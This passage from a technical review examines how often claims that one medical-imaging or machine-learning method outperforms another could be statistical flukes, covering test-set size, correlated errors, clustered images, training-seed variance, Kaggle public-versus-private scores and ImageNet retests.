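|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.208 | 0.35 | 1,180 |
| 0.67 | 0.160 | 0.31 | 695 |
| 0.82 | 0.118 | 0.25 | 380 |
| 0.95 | 0.062 | 0.11 | 107 |
| 0.99 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 23 |

The survey advises using a test set of 620 images, ten times the present median, for a lead of 0.01, which roughly matches the second row. At a correlation of 0.95, the same lead would require less than twice the median, and at 0.99 the median test set would be more than large enough.

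The Decathlon's entrants were separate teams, each with its own software and its own way of preparing the images. A conference paper often compares a new method with the network it modifies, with both trained on the same data, prepared the same way. Two such methods probably fail on the same difficult scans far more often than two contest entries do. The quartiles that the survey used to test its robustness describe the variation among pairs of contest entries, so they don't cover this possibility.

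Papers seldom report the correlation, but readers can work it out from one detailed study. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a published method that finds blur, pen marks, folds and air bubbles in microscope slides of tissue. They compared it with the same method without one added training term, and with GrandQC, a system from a different group. The added term raised the score from 0.673 to 0.688, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.034 for the gain. GrandQC led the rebuilt method by more, 0.062, but the interval for that lead was about ten times as wide, from −0.068 to 0.213.

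Applying the variance formula to the widths of these intervals and those for the separate scores gives a correlation of about 0.67 between the rebuilt method and GrandQC, and above 0.99 between the method and its own baseline. The exact match with the Decathlon's median must be partly luck, because there were only 24 slides and the score was pooled over all of them instead of being a mean of per-image scores. But the difference between the two kinds of pair is so large that it is unlikely to be peculiar to this benchmark.

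Raising the correlation from 0.67 to 0.95 would shrink the standard error of every lead by about 60%. Only papers whose current probability is above about 26% would then remain above 5%. Since 25% of the papers are above 30%, the share above 5%, which is the survey's headline figure, would probably fall from 53% to a little over a quarter.

Applying that correction to all the papers would be too generous. The survey compares the winner with the runner-up, which may be a competitor's method rather than the baseline the winner modifies. The right correlation probably varies widely between papers, and nobody can say how many belong in each group without their per-image scores. As far as the correlation is concerned, the 53% looks more like an upper estimate than a central one.

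Researchers who check their own comparisons with Claims Reloaded enter each method's Dice score for every image, so the correlation comes from the data.

### Why an outline needs fewer test images than a label

Segmentation papers had about an eighth as many test images as classification papers, but a smaller share of the segmentation papers exceeded the 5% cutoff. Christodoulou and colleagues explain this by the amount of information each image provides. A classified image provides one bit, because its label is either right or wrong, while a segmented image provides one bit per pixel.

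André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared the precision of segmentation and classification results. They fitted a smooth distribution to the results for each combination of model and task, covering 19 models on 12 segmentation tasks and 19 models on 12 classification tasks. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets of various sizes from each distribution and calculated confidence intervals. An interval 0.1 wide typically required about 50 images in segmentation and about 250 in classification. Within segmentation, the median combination of model and task required about 250 images for an interval 0.05 wide, but a quarter of the combinations required fewer than 50.

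André and colleagues found that one segmented image gives about as much statistical precision as five classified ones. The ratio is far smaller than the number of pixels in an image, which can be a million, because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. It follows from the spread of the per-image scores, since the width of a 95% interval is roughly 3.9 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt n$. An interval 0.1 wide with 250 images implies a standard deviation of 0.40, which is what right-or-wrong scores have at an accuracy of 80%. The same width with 50 images implies a standard deviation of 0.18, which is normal for Dice scores.

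The advantage comes from partial credit. Most outlines are partly right, so their scores cluster around the mean instead of being either 0 or 1. On a task where methods either find a small lesion or miss it completely, Dice scores would behave much like classification results, and the advantage would mostly disappear.

More information per image explains only part of the gap between 53% and 86%, because segmentation papers' smaller test sets cancel most of the benefit. In the running classification example, the survey's rule for overlaps gave a standard error of 2.4 points with 500 images, while the composite segmentation paper has a standard error of 2.0 points with 62 images. The rest of the gap may arise because some segmentation papers have high Dice scores and therefore little spread, and because the classification rule often assumes more disagreement between methods than is likely.

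### Lopsided scores and missed lesions

Dice scores do not follow a normal distribution. André and colleagues tested the normal and ten other standard distributions on each model's scores for each task, and concluded that none fitted adequately. The scores typically peak near the top of the scale, with a long tail of failures below.

The t formula assumes that the differences between paired scores are normally distributed, even if the scores themselves are not. Subtracting one lopsided set of scores from another removes some of the asymmetry, and averages over many images are closer to normally distributed than scores on single images. In simulations by André and colleagues, 95% intervals based on the t distribution contained the true mean Dice score 92.5% of the time with 10 images. With 50 or more, the t method and the better resampling methods performed about equally well. The failures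 mostly involved distributions with extreme outliers.

The shape of the distribution is probably a minor problem for a paper with 62 images, but it matters more for the quarter of papers with 25 or fewer. The simulations are only indirect evidence, because they concern one method's mean and count misses on both sides. The probability of a false claim depends on only one tail, where a skewed distribution does more harm.

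Outliers can easily produce a lead of the usual size. Suppose A and B tie on 61 of 62 images, and on the last one A scores 0.62 while B misses the tumour and scores 0. A's mean is then 0.01 higher, the median lead in the survey. The formula gives a probability of 0.16, but one image is too few to estimate how often B misses tumours that A finds.

Some researchers therefore use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), a comparison of adapted general-purpose models with purpose-built ones, prefers it to a paired t-test because per-image Dice scores are strongly skewed to the left. The paper also points out that the test measures the consistency of a gain rather than its size, so a tiny gain on most images can be significant when a larger but erratic one is not. A method that is slightly better on most images but fails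 badly on a few could pass the test and still have the lower mean. Outperformance claims are nearly always about the mean, which the Wilcoxon test does not check.

### Fewer patients than images

The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but the slices in a brain scan all come from one patient. Counting slices therefore makes $n$ too large and the calculated probability of a false claim too low.

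The size of the error depends on how similar the differences between the two methods are within a patient. With $m$ images per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between those differences, the variance of the lead is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With six slices per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5. A paper with an apparent probability of 5% would then have an actual probability of about 15%.

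Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated more extreme cases for classification scores. Their test sets had 50 to 200 groups, such as patients, with 100 to 300 observations per group. When all the observations in a group were strongly correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true value only 20% to 40% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the grouping contained it close to 95% of the time. Few segmentation papers test on hundreds of slices per patient, so ignoring the grouping will usually distort their intervals less.

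The remedy is well known, and some researchers in the field use it. *Automatic brain tumor segmentation in 2D intra-operative ultrasound images* (2024) compares Dice scores with a regression that groups slices by patient. The survey's calculation doesn't adjust for this, which makes the 53% too low. But the survey also probably underestimates the correlation between methods, which would make the 53% too high, and the published figures give no good way to tell which effect is larger.

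Even independent cases can carry less information than their number suggests, if the score gives them unequal weight. The pathology study by Moutselos and Maglogiannis is an example. Their score pools the pixels of all 24 slides and calculates one overlap from the total, so a slide with a large marked area counts for more than a slide with a small one. Four slides contained 70% of the marked pixels that entered the score. To express this as a sample size, they used a formula due to Kish:

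$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the marked area on slide $i$. If all slides had equal areas, the result would be the number of slides that contribute. Here it was 6.2.

With so little information, the 95% interval for a single method's score was nearly 0.4 wide. The original publication reported scores of 0.784 for the method and 0.762 for GrandQC. In the reconstruction, GrandQC led by 0.755 to 0.688. Neither ranking was statistically supported. The reconstructed result also depended on whether to count the dark spots and foreign objects that GrandQC marks, a category the benchmark's annotations lack. Leaving those marks out lowered GrandQC's score to 0.691, practically a tie with the method's 0.688.

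The t formula does not apply to a pooled score, which is not a mean of per-image values. Moutselos and Maglogiannis instead resampled whole slides, using the same slides for both methods each time, and recalculated the pooled score for every resample. A reader with only the results table cannot do this. Entering 24 in the formula as the number of images would treat a score that depends mostly on four slides as an average over 24.

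## Adding the variation between training runs

The probabilities of a false claim in the two surveys apply to pairs of trained models. A hospital choosing between two finished products needs this information. Most conference papers make the broader claim that a new training method is better and that other researchers who adopt it can therefore expect better models too.

A claim that method A is better than method B has to account for random variation between training runs. Training a neural network starts from random weights, uses the training images in a random order, and often rotates or crops them randomly. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so a researcher who trains each method with only one seed may be comparing a lucky run of A with an unlucky run of B.

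Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, retrained three published systems seven or ten times each. The systems detect prostate cancer, detect pancreatic cancer and estimate whether a lung nodule is malignant. The researchers compared runs of the same system by paired bootstrapping, a significance test that resamples the test cases but keeps the trained models fixed. Although the runs being compared used the same method, 26 of the 174 comparisons (15%) gave a p-value below 0.05, three times the nominal rate. Some runs probably did produce better models, so these results may well have been correct about the trained models and misleading only as evidence about methods. The 15% is a rough estimate because the 174 comparisons count every pair in both directions and involve only 24 trained systems.

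Segmentation has the same problem. *Random effects during training* (2024) trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, with 50 seeds on each of three tasks. On a held-out test set, the best seed significantly outperformed between 0% and 76% of the others, depending on the task. Choosing the best of 50 runs exaggerates the effect, but researchers who report only their best run make the same kind of choice. In *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results*, Li and Qin (2026) ran their method five times on brain tumour scans, with labels for a tenth of the training data. The median run had a Dice score of 0.853, below the 0.857 of the strongest rival evaluated in the same way, but the best run scored 0.865, which would have supported a claim of outperformance if reported alone.

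### A seed term in the standard error

Sanchez and colleagues extended the survey's formulas to claims about methods. For segmentation, they add two terms to the squared standard error of the lead:

$$SE_{\text{total}}^2 = SE^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

Here $SE$ is the standard error due to the test images alone, and $\delta$ is the standard deviation of a method's score across seeds. The terms add because the two methods' seeds are independent. For classification, they draw each accuracy from a normal distribution around the reported value, with standard deviation $\delta$, then calculate the probability of a false claim as before.

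They set $\delta$ to 0.01 for every method, roughly the median of the values in the two repeat-training studies above, which ranged from 0.002 for pancreas segmentation to 0.024 for one of the lung nodule networks. Most of the classification values are for the area under the curve, so using them for accuracy is a further approximation.

On a small test set the extra terms make a modest difference. The composite segmentation paper, with 62 images and a lead of 0.01, goes from a probability of 0.31 to 0.34, and the running classification example goes from 0.21 to 0.30. The effect is much greater on large test sets, because $SE$ shrinks towards zero while $\delta$ stays the same. With unlimited test images and one run of each method, the standard deviation of the lead is

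$$\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.0141.$$

A lead of 0.01 is then 0.71 standard deviations, so the probability of a false claim is 0.24. More test images can't lower it further. To lower the probability to 0.05, the lead has to be 1.645 times 0.0141, or about 0.023.

Training each method $k$ times and averaging the scores shrinks the two seed terms by a factor of $k$. The table assumes unlimited test data and $\delta = 0.01$.

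| Runs of each method | Probability of a false claim for a lead of 0.01 | Lead needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

These figures treat $\delta$ as known. Researchers who estimated it from their own five runs of each method would need a lead of about 0.012 instead of 0.010.

*Nanopath* (2026), a system for training pathology image models, already uses a threshold of this kind. It reports a seed standard deviation of 0.0017 and counts only gains of at least 0.004 as reliable. The one-run formula gives 0.0039 for that standard deviation.

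The required lead is larger when the test set is finite. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that a segmentation paper with fewer than 100 test images should have a lead of more than 0.04. They derived such thresholds by simulation and did not recalculate the probabilities for the surveyed papers, so there are no versions of the 86% and 53% figures that account for variation between training runs.

### How much seed variation remains on a large test set

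The minimum of 0.24 depends on $\delta$ staying at 0.01 however large the test set is. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. They expect overall variation to decrease on larger test sets and warn that their estimates may be too high there. Their table lists test sets of 16 to 188 cases. Bosma and colleagues' original paper gives larger test sets for the tasks taken from it, of 139 to 602 cases, but these are also small.

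Seed variation shrinks on larger test sets because much of it is test-set noise. Retraining a network mostly changes its answers on borderline images. If each run gets a different handful of them wrong, the scores will vary on a small test set even when all the runs are equally accurate on the full population.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained one network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the 10,000 test images, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points across runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage hardly carried over. He estimated that the true accuracy of the runs had a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

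For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derived a formula for the variation across seeds on a test set of $n$ images:

$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{\text{error rate}}{2n} + \tau^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracy. It assumes that the runs' votes are calibrated, so that of the images which 70% of runs label as diseased, about 70% really are. With an error rate of 10% and 500 test images, the first term alone gives a $\delta$ of 0.01. That is the value Sanchez and colleagues chose, at the median test set size of the classification survey. So a seed standard deviation of 0.01 on 500 images is compatible with every seed producing an equally good model.

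The standard error already includes the first term, because an image that one run happens to get wrong is often a discordant case and so counts towards the noise in the comparison. Only $\tau^2$ needs to be added. If both methods had Jordan's $\tau$ of 0.033 points, a lead of about 0.08 points would be enough on an unlimited test set, compared with 2.3 points under the assumption of Sanchez and colleagues.

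However, $\tau$ may be larger in medical imaging. Jordan found that it was several times larger when the test images came from a different source than the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, $\tau$ was 0.034 points on the usual test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. It was about 2.1 points for a language model that was unstable when he adapted it to a small dataset.

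Some of the variation between Bosma and colleagues' prostate segmentation networks seems to be real. On 139 scans from other institutions, the individual networks had a mean Dice score of 0.858, with a standard deviation of 0.017 between networks. At that mean, the survey's curve gives a spread of about 0.107 between scans. If retraining shifted the score on each scan independently, the mean would vary by at most $0.107/\sqrt{139}$, or about 0.009. The remaining variation, about 0.014, would persist however many scans from that source the researchers added. Not all of it comes from the seeds, because the networks also trained on different parts of the training data.

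Results from other segmentation papers fit this pattern. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* trained one network with five seeds. The standard deviation of its Dice score was 0.005 to 0.006 on the datasets it had trained on and 0.014 to 0.020 on two others. *Efficient Dermoscopic Lesion Segmentation* (Liu and Xu, 2026) trained and tested on photographs of skin lesions from the same merged collection, and its standard deviations over three seeds were 0.0005 to 0.0011 on 400 images. Its method led an older network by 0.001 on average, and which of the two scored higher changed from seed to seed. The test images were a larger source of uncertainty than the seeds, since the 95% interval for that lead ran from −0.005 to 0.007.

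A $\delta$ of 0.01 therefore seems reasonable for a network tested at a different hospital, but much too large for many networks tested on held-out images from the same source. For those networks, a large enough test set can make a one-point lead convincing even if each method is trained only once.

### Sources of variance in five benchmarks

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared run-to-run variation with other sources of random variation. They used five tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 images, segmenting everyday photographs, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source of variation, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. The sources included the split of the data into training and test sets, the initial weights, the order of the training examples and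 random changes to the images. They also repeated the search for good settings, such as the learning rate, 20 times with each of three search methods.

Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the examples or repeating the hyperparameter search. On the classification tasks, the standard error formula for a single accuracy closely predicted the variation from redrawing the data. This suggests that most of this variation came from the limited size of the test sets.

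The average published improvement over the previous record was about $2.0\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score with all sources of variation combined. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$. Under a flat prior, an improvement of average size therefore has about a 0.08 probability of being false, and one half that size has about a 0.24 probability.

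Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated three rules for deciding that A is better than B. One rule compares single scores and requires a lead of $2\sigma$. Another requires the same lead but compares averages over 50 runs. The third, their own, estimates how often A beats B when both are rerun with new data splits and seeds. It accepts A if this share is significantly above 50% and could plausibly exceed 75%.

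| Rule | False alarms when the methods are equal | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of $2\sigma$, single scores | about 10% | about 75% |
| Lead of $2\sigma$, averages over 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging makes the second rule miss more because the threshold is too high. A method that wins 75% of the time has a true lead of only about $0.95\sigma$. With single scores, chance sometimes lifts the observed lead above $2\sigma$, but averaging reduces the effect of chance, so the observed lead usually stays below the threshold. The usual practice of claiming any lead is far looser than any of these rules and has a false-alarm rate of about one half.

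Later work confirms that seeds can change rankings when methods differ only slightly, as in the skin lesion comparison. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the variance from initial weights on finite test sets, so, given Jordan's results, much of that variance for ordinary image classifiers is probably the same test-set noise that redrawing the data produces.

Variation between training runs can also be larger than the sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which describes adapting a language model with different training recipes, reports variation between runs of about twice the sampling error on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Chance errors on separate questions cannot produce more variation than the sampling error, so these runs must have differed in true accuracy.

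### Du's protocol with three seeds

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a check for researchers who can do only a few runs. They train the old and the new method with the same seed, record the difference in accuracy, and repeat this for several seeds. They may claim an improvement only if a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the differences, lies entirely above zero and a sign-flip test gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

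The sign-flip test assumes that, if the methods are equally good, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. It therefore compares the observed average with the averages under all combinations of plus and minus signs. Three differences have $2^3 = 8$ combinations. Even if all three favour the new method, the observed combination and the one with every sign reversed are both at least as extreme as the data, so the p-value is at least 2/8, or 0.25, and no improvement can pass the test, however large it is.

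Du tried the protocol with three seeds on two image datasets and a collection of news headlines. None of the six modified methods passed. The lowest p-values were 0.24, slightly below the theoretical minimum of 0.25 only because the program drew sign combinations at random instead of listing all eight. Du presents the failures as deliberate caution, but even a gain of 50 points would have failed with only three seeds.

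With $k$ seeds the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^k$:

| Seeds | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

The protocol still can't detect any gain with five seeds, although Du writes that five or more give it reasonable power to detect moderate effects. With six, it accepts a gain only if all six differences are positive. Suppose the true gain is one point and each method's scores have a standard deviation of one point across seeds. The new method then scores higher in about 76% of individual comparisons, but it scores higher in all six only about 19% of the time.

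The bootstrap interval has the opposite weakness and excludes zero too easily when there are few seeds. Every resampled average lies between the smallest and largest observed differences, so the whole interval is above zero whenever all the differences are positive. With three seeds and equally good methods, this happens by chance one time in eight. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports such intervals for four seeds and correctly cautions that an interval excluding zero shows agreement across those runs, not significance.

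Du also tested the protocol with no improvement to find by comparing a method with itself under the same seeds. Every difference was exactly zero. This confirms that the training program is reproducible, but it doesn't measure how often the protocol falsely indicates an improvement. A more useful check would compare runs of one method with different seeds, as Bosma and colleagues did.

Du designed two news headline methods to improve accuracy by about half a point to a point, and the measured gains were 0.64 and 1.03 points. An ordinary t-test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003. Du considers these too optimistic, but the t-test may have been right, since the gains were close to what the methods were designed to produce. A t-test can reach significance with three seeds because it uses the size of the differences as well as their signs, although three values are too few to check its assumption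 of normality.

### How many runs a claim needs

Six seeds are the minimum for Du's test, but a reliable result usually takes more. The standard formula for the number of runs of each method, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies to the training of language models, is

$$k = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true gain, $\sigma$ is the seed standard deviation, and the two numbers are those for 5% significance and 80% power. If the gain equals the seed standard deviation, each method needs 16 runs. If it is only two fifths as large, each needs 99. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs to detect a method that wins 75% of the time, because they ask for 95% power.

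Few medical imaging researchers have enough computing time for this. Training one of Bosma and colleagues' nnU-Net systems, which combine five networks, took about 180 GPU hours. They advise five to ten repetitions, so comparing two such methods would take between 1,800 and 3,600 hours. For large language models, even a second run may be too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how much the score fluctuates across the last saved versions of the model from a single run. *What Broke & Why* rejects this as a basis for choosing the number of seeds, because fluctuations within a run do not measure the spread between runs.

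Extra runs also can't make up for a small test set, because every run is scored on the same test cases. Bouthillier and colleagues found that averaging up to 100 runs with different initial weights was, at best, about as precise as two repetitions in which everything varied, including the data. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives a similar example for programs that learn to navigate simulated mazes. Measuring the gap between two kinds of network to within five points took 21 seeds for a claim about only the 64 test mazes, and 178 for a claim that also covered new mazes.

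## Contest entries and image classifiers scored on a second test set

The earlier sections used probabilities to estimate what other test cases might have shown. When a second test set exists, researchers can score the same models on both and see whether the ranking holds. This check needs no prior and no assumption about how much two methods' errors overlap, because the scores already reflect the actual overlap.

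Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the best model for a dataset, gives every contest entry two scores. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). Entrants receive all the test cases without the answers. Kaggle randomly divides the cases into a public part and a private part, and doesn't reveal which cases are in each. A leaderboard shows the public scores during the contest. The private scores appear only at the end and determine the winner.

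### Eight medical imaging contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, studied eight Kaggle contests, five on detecting or diagnosing disease and three on segmentation. For each entry, they took the difference between its public and private scores. They compared the spread of these differences, which they call the evaluation noise, with the winner gap, the difference in score between the best entry and the entry at the top-10% mark.

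The evaluation noise was larger than the winner gap in five of the eight contests, including those on lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding inside the skull. In a sixth, on outlining air around the lungs in chest X-rays, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than the winner gap. The winner gap exceeded the noise only in the other two, on signs of COVID-19 and on outlining nerves in ultrasound images.

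An earlier version of the study, Varoquaux and Cheplygina's *How I failed machine learning in medical imaging* (2021), gives the sizes of four of the eight contests.

| Contest | Test images | Entries | Largest quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 120 | 313 | Evaluation noise |
| Lung cancer, CT scans | at most 1,000 | 394 | Evaluation noise |
| Air around the lungs, X-rays | at most 6,000 | 350 | Drop from public to private |
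| Nerves, ultrasound | 5,500 | 922 | Winner gap |

Small test sets are enough to explain the first two rows. In the talk *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, Varoquaux gives confidence intervals for an accuracy of 80%. They extend about 8 points either way with 100 test cases, 2.5 points with 1,000 and 0.8 points with 10,000.

Size can't be the only reason, though. For the 2019 contest on bleeding inside the skull, the radiology society RSNA and its partners assembled more than 25,000 CT exams across the training and test sets. The noise probably exceeded the winner gap in that contest because the leading entries had nearly equal scores.

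Varoquaux and Cheplygina interpret the drop in the X-ray contest as a sign that entrants had overfitted their models to the public scores. They also say that a difference between the two sets of images could cause such a drop. In either case, a drop that affects all entries equally doesn't change their order.

### From evaluation noise to a claim about first place

The evaluation noise is closely related to the standard error of a lead. If the private images are harder for all entries, every difference shifts by the same amount, which changes the mean of the differences but not their spread. The spread reflects only the noise that is specific to each entry. Let $\eta^2$ be the variance of this specific noise on one test set, and suppose that the public and private sets are equally large. Then

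$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{private}_i - \text{public}_i) = \eta^2 + \eta^2 = 2\eta^2$$

across entries, because each difference contains one error from each set. A's lead over B on a single set also contains two such errors, one from each entry, so its variance is $2\eta^2$ as well. For a typical pair of entries, the evaluation noise therefore equals the standard error of the lead.

Two entries built from shared code may share more errors than a typical pair, in which case the evaluation noise overstates the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. Overfitting can also inflate the evaluation noise, because entries tuned heavily to the public scores drop more than the rest on the second test set.

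The winner gap is partly luck too. Suppose the 394 entries in the lung cancer contest were equally good and had independent errors. The best would score about $2.95\eta$ above the average and the entry at the top-10% mark about $1.28\eta$ above it, so the winner gap would be $1.67\eta$, or about 1.2 times the evaluation noise of $1.41\eta$. If the public set held only 30% of the images, the ratio would be about 0.9. Equally good entries can therefore easily produce a winner gap as large as the evaluation noise. Varoquaux and Cheplygina conclude that the winners of the COVID-19 and nerve contests made substantial improvements, but a gap only slightly above the noise would be weak evidence of that.

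Most outperformance claims compare the best method with its closest rival, but the winner gap compares the winner with the top-10% mark, which is about 39th place in the lung cancer contest and 92nd in the nerve contest. If the winner's lead over 39th place is within the noise, its lead over second place is smaller still and has little support, unless the top two share unusually many errors. But a clear lead over 92nd place is almost no evidence that the winner is better than the runner-up. The study also doesn't count how often the leading entries changed places, so it gives no estimate of the share of false claims.

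A lead smaller than the noise may still be real, but the contest results can't confirm it. Varoquaux and Cheplygina claim more than this evidence supports when they write, in an essay for the OECD, that the top algorithms in most of these contests are "not practically better or worse than one another".

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. Later studies resampled the data to test how stable the ranking was. First place was secure, but second and third could have swapped, and both were well ahead of fourth. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings to raise its public score, and it finished eighth.

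### New photographs for old benchmarks

Results on large collections of photographs look far more stable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. They then used both the old and new images to score a wide range of models from about ten years of research.

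Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Straight lines fit the relationship between old and new accuracy well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

Because the slopes are greater than 1, a lead of one percentage point on the old images corresponds on average to a lead of 1.7 or 1.1 points on the new ones. If the newer models had merely adapted to the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones.

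Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this on ImageNet, they built another set from the same pool of candidates, using the images that the largest share of human labellers had matched to the class. The models scored about 2 points higher on this set than on the original. Small choices in how researchers collect images can therefore change every score by more than ten points while leaving the order of the models nearly the same.

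### Public and private scores in 120 contests

The new photographs cover only two benchmarks, but Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference between the two scores was under two points, and it was about as often positive as negative.

Five contests had larger differences. In one, the organisers had not split the test data randomly. The others had very little independent data. One had a public set of 90 cases, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. The last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum size for a test set to guard against overfitting.

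The four accuracy contests with the most submissions were far above this minimum, with private sets of about 139,000 to 1.2 million cases, whereas the schizophrenia contest had 120 images in total.

In two of those four contests, the top 10% of submissions showed systematic differences of about one point between public and private accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues call this a small effect, which seems right for estimating how accurate a model is. The difference is also as large as the median lead in the survey of medical imaging papers, but it wouldn't change the order of the leading entries if they all shared it.

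Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left changes in rank out of their analysis. When many entrants have almost the same score, small random errors in the scores can move them many places. Such moves could be mistaken for overfitting in their study, but they are the main concern for a claim that one method beats another. The finding of little overfitting therefore doesn't settle whether the leading entries were in the right order.

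Recent papers mostly repeat these conclusions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) uses both studies to argue that rankings survived years of test-set reuse, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the same observation. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, adds that public and private scores generally move in parallel over time but can both vary considerably. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automatic searches that choose model settings by a noisy score. It finds that choosing this way led to no loss of performance in about 60% of searches and some loss in the rest.

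### How alike image classifiers are

Rankings on photographs are stable partly because the models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected. For each of the 2,145 pairs, it measured the share of images on which the two models were both right or both wrong. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had the same accuracies but made their mistakes independently.

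The images that one classifier got right and the other got wrong therefore made up about 15% of the total instead of 38%. This reduces the standard error of a lead by 37%, as much as testing on about 2.5 times as many images would.

The same measurement helps with the medical survey, where Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume an overlap. At the ImageNet models' average accuracy of 75.6%, a disagreement of 15% implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two models' errors. With that correlation, the methods in the running classification example would disagree on about 10% of images, rather than the 29% implied by the survey's rule. Card and colleagues assumed the same 10% rate for language models. Medical classifiers may be more or less alike than ImageNet models.

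Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 original images and still have a 95% probability that every measured accuracy is within one point of the truth. If nobody chooses models by looking at their test scores, a standard bound allows about 257,000 models. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. But errors of up to one point could still reverse the ranking of two models that are half a point apart.

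### Distant models and close neighbours

The next table gives the probability that the worse of two models scores higher on a test set, for several true differences in accuracy. It assumes the two models disagree on 15% of images, the ImageNet average.

| True difference | 500 images | 2,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 39% | 28% | 10% | 0.2% |
| 1 point | 28% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
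| 2 points | 12% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

One-point differences are often wrong when measured on a few hundred test images, as in many medical papers, but would almost never be wrong on ImageNet's much larger original test set. This difference in size explains most of the apparent conflict between the medical contests and the studies of photographs.

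A benchmark for search engines shows how uncertain a ranking can be on a small sample. *MS MARCO* (2021) analyses a public leaderboard with 5,793 queries and a private test with 45. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 45 queries, the system at the top of the public leaderboard ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the score they used.

The gaps in accuracy between models matter as much as the size of the test set when ranking them. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and most pairs were so far apart that even a few hundred images would have ordered them correctly. Only 65 of the 2,145 pairs were neighbours in the ranking. If every second neighbouring pair were in the wrong order, more than 98% of all pairs would still be right, and a plot of old against new accuracy would look almost the same. A new paper's claim usually concerns a neighbouring pair, the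 new method and the best earlier one.

The order at the top of the ImageNet ranking changed on the new images. The leading model had scored 82.9% on the original images and the fourth-placed model 82.5%. On the new images, both scored 72.2% when rounded to one decimal place, but the fourth-placed model moved up to first and the leader fell to third.

The original order may still be right. If the two models disagreed on 15% of images, their 0.4-point difference on the original 50,000 images was more than two standard errors. The new set had only 10,000 images, so the standard error of the difference was more than twice as large. Even if the true difference was exactly 0.4 points, the models would tie or swap places on a new set of that size about one time in seven.

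## Language-processing papers on GLUE, SQuAD and machine translation

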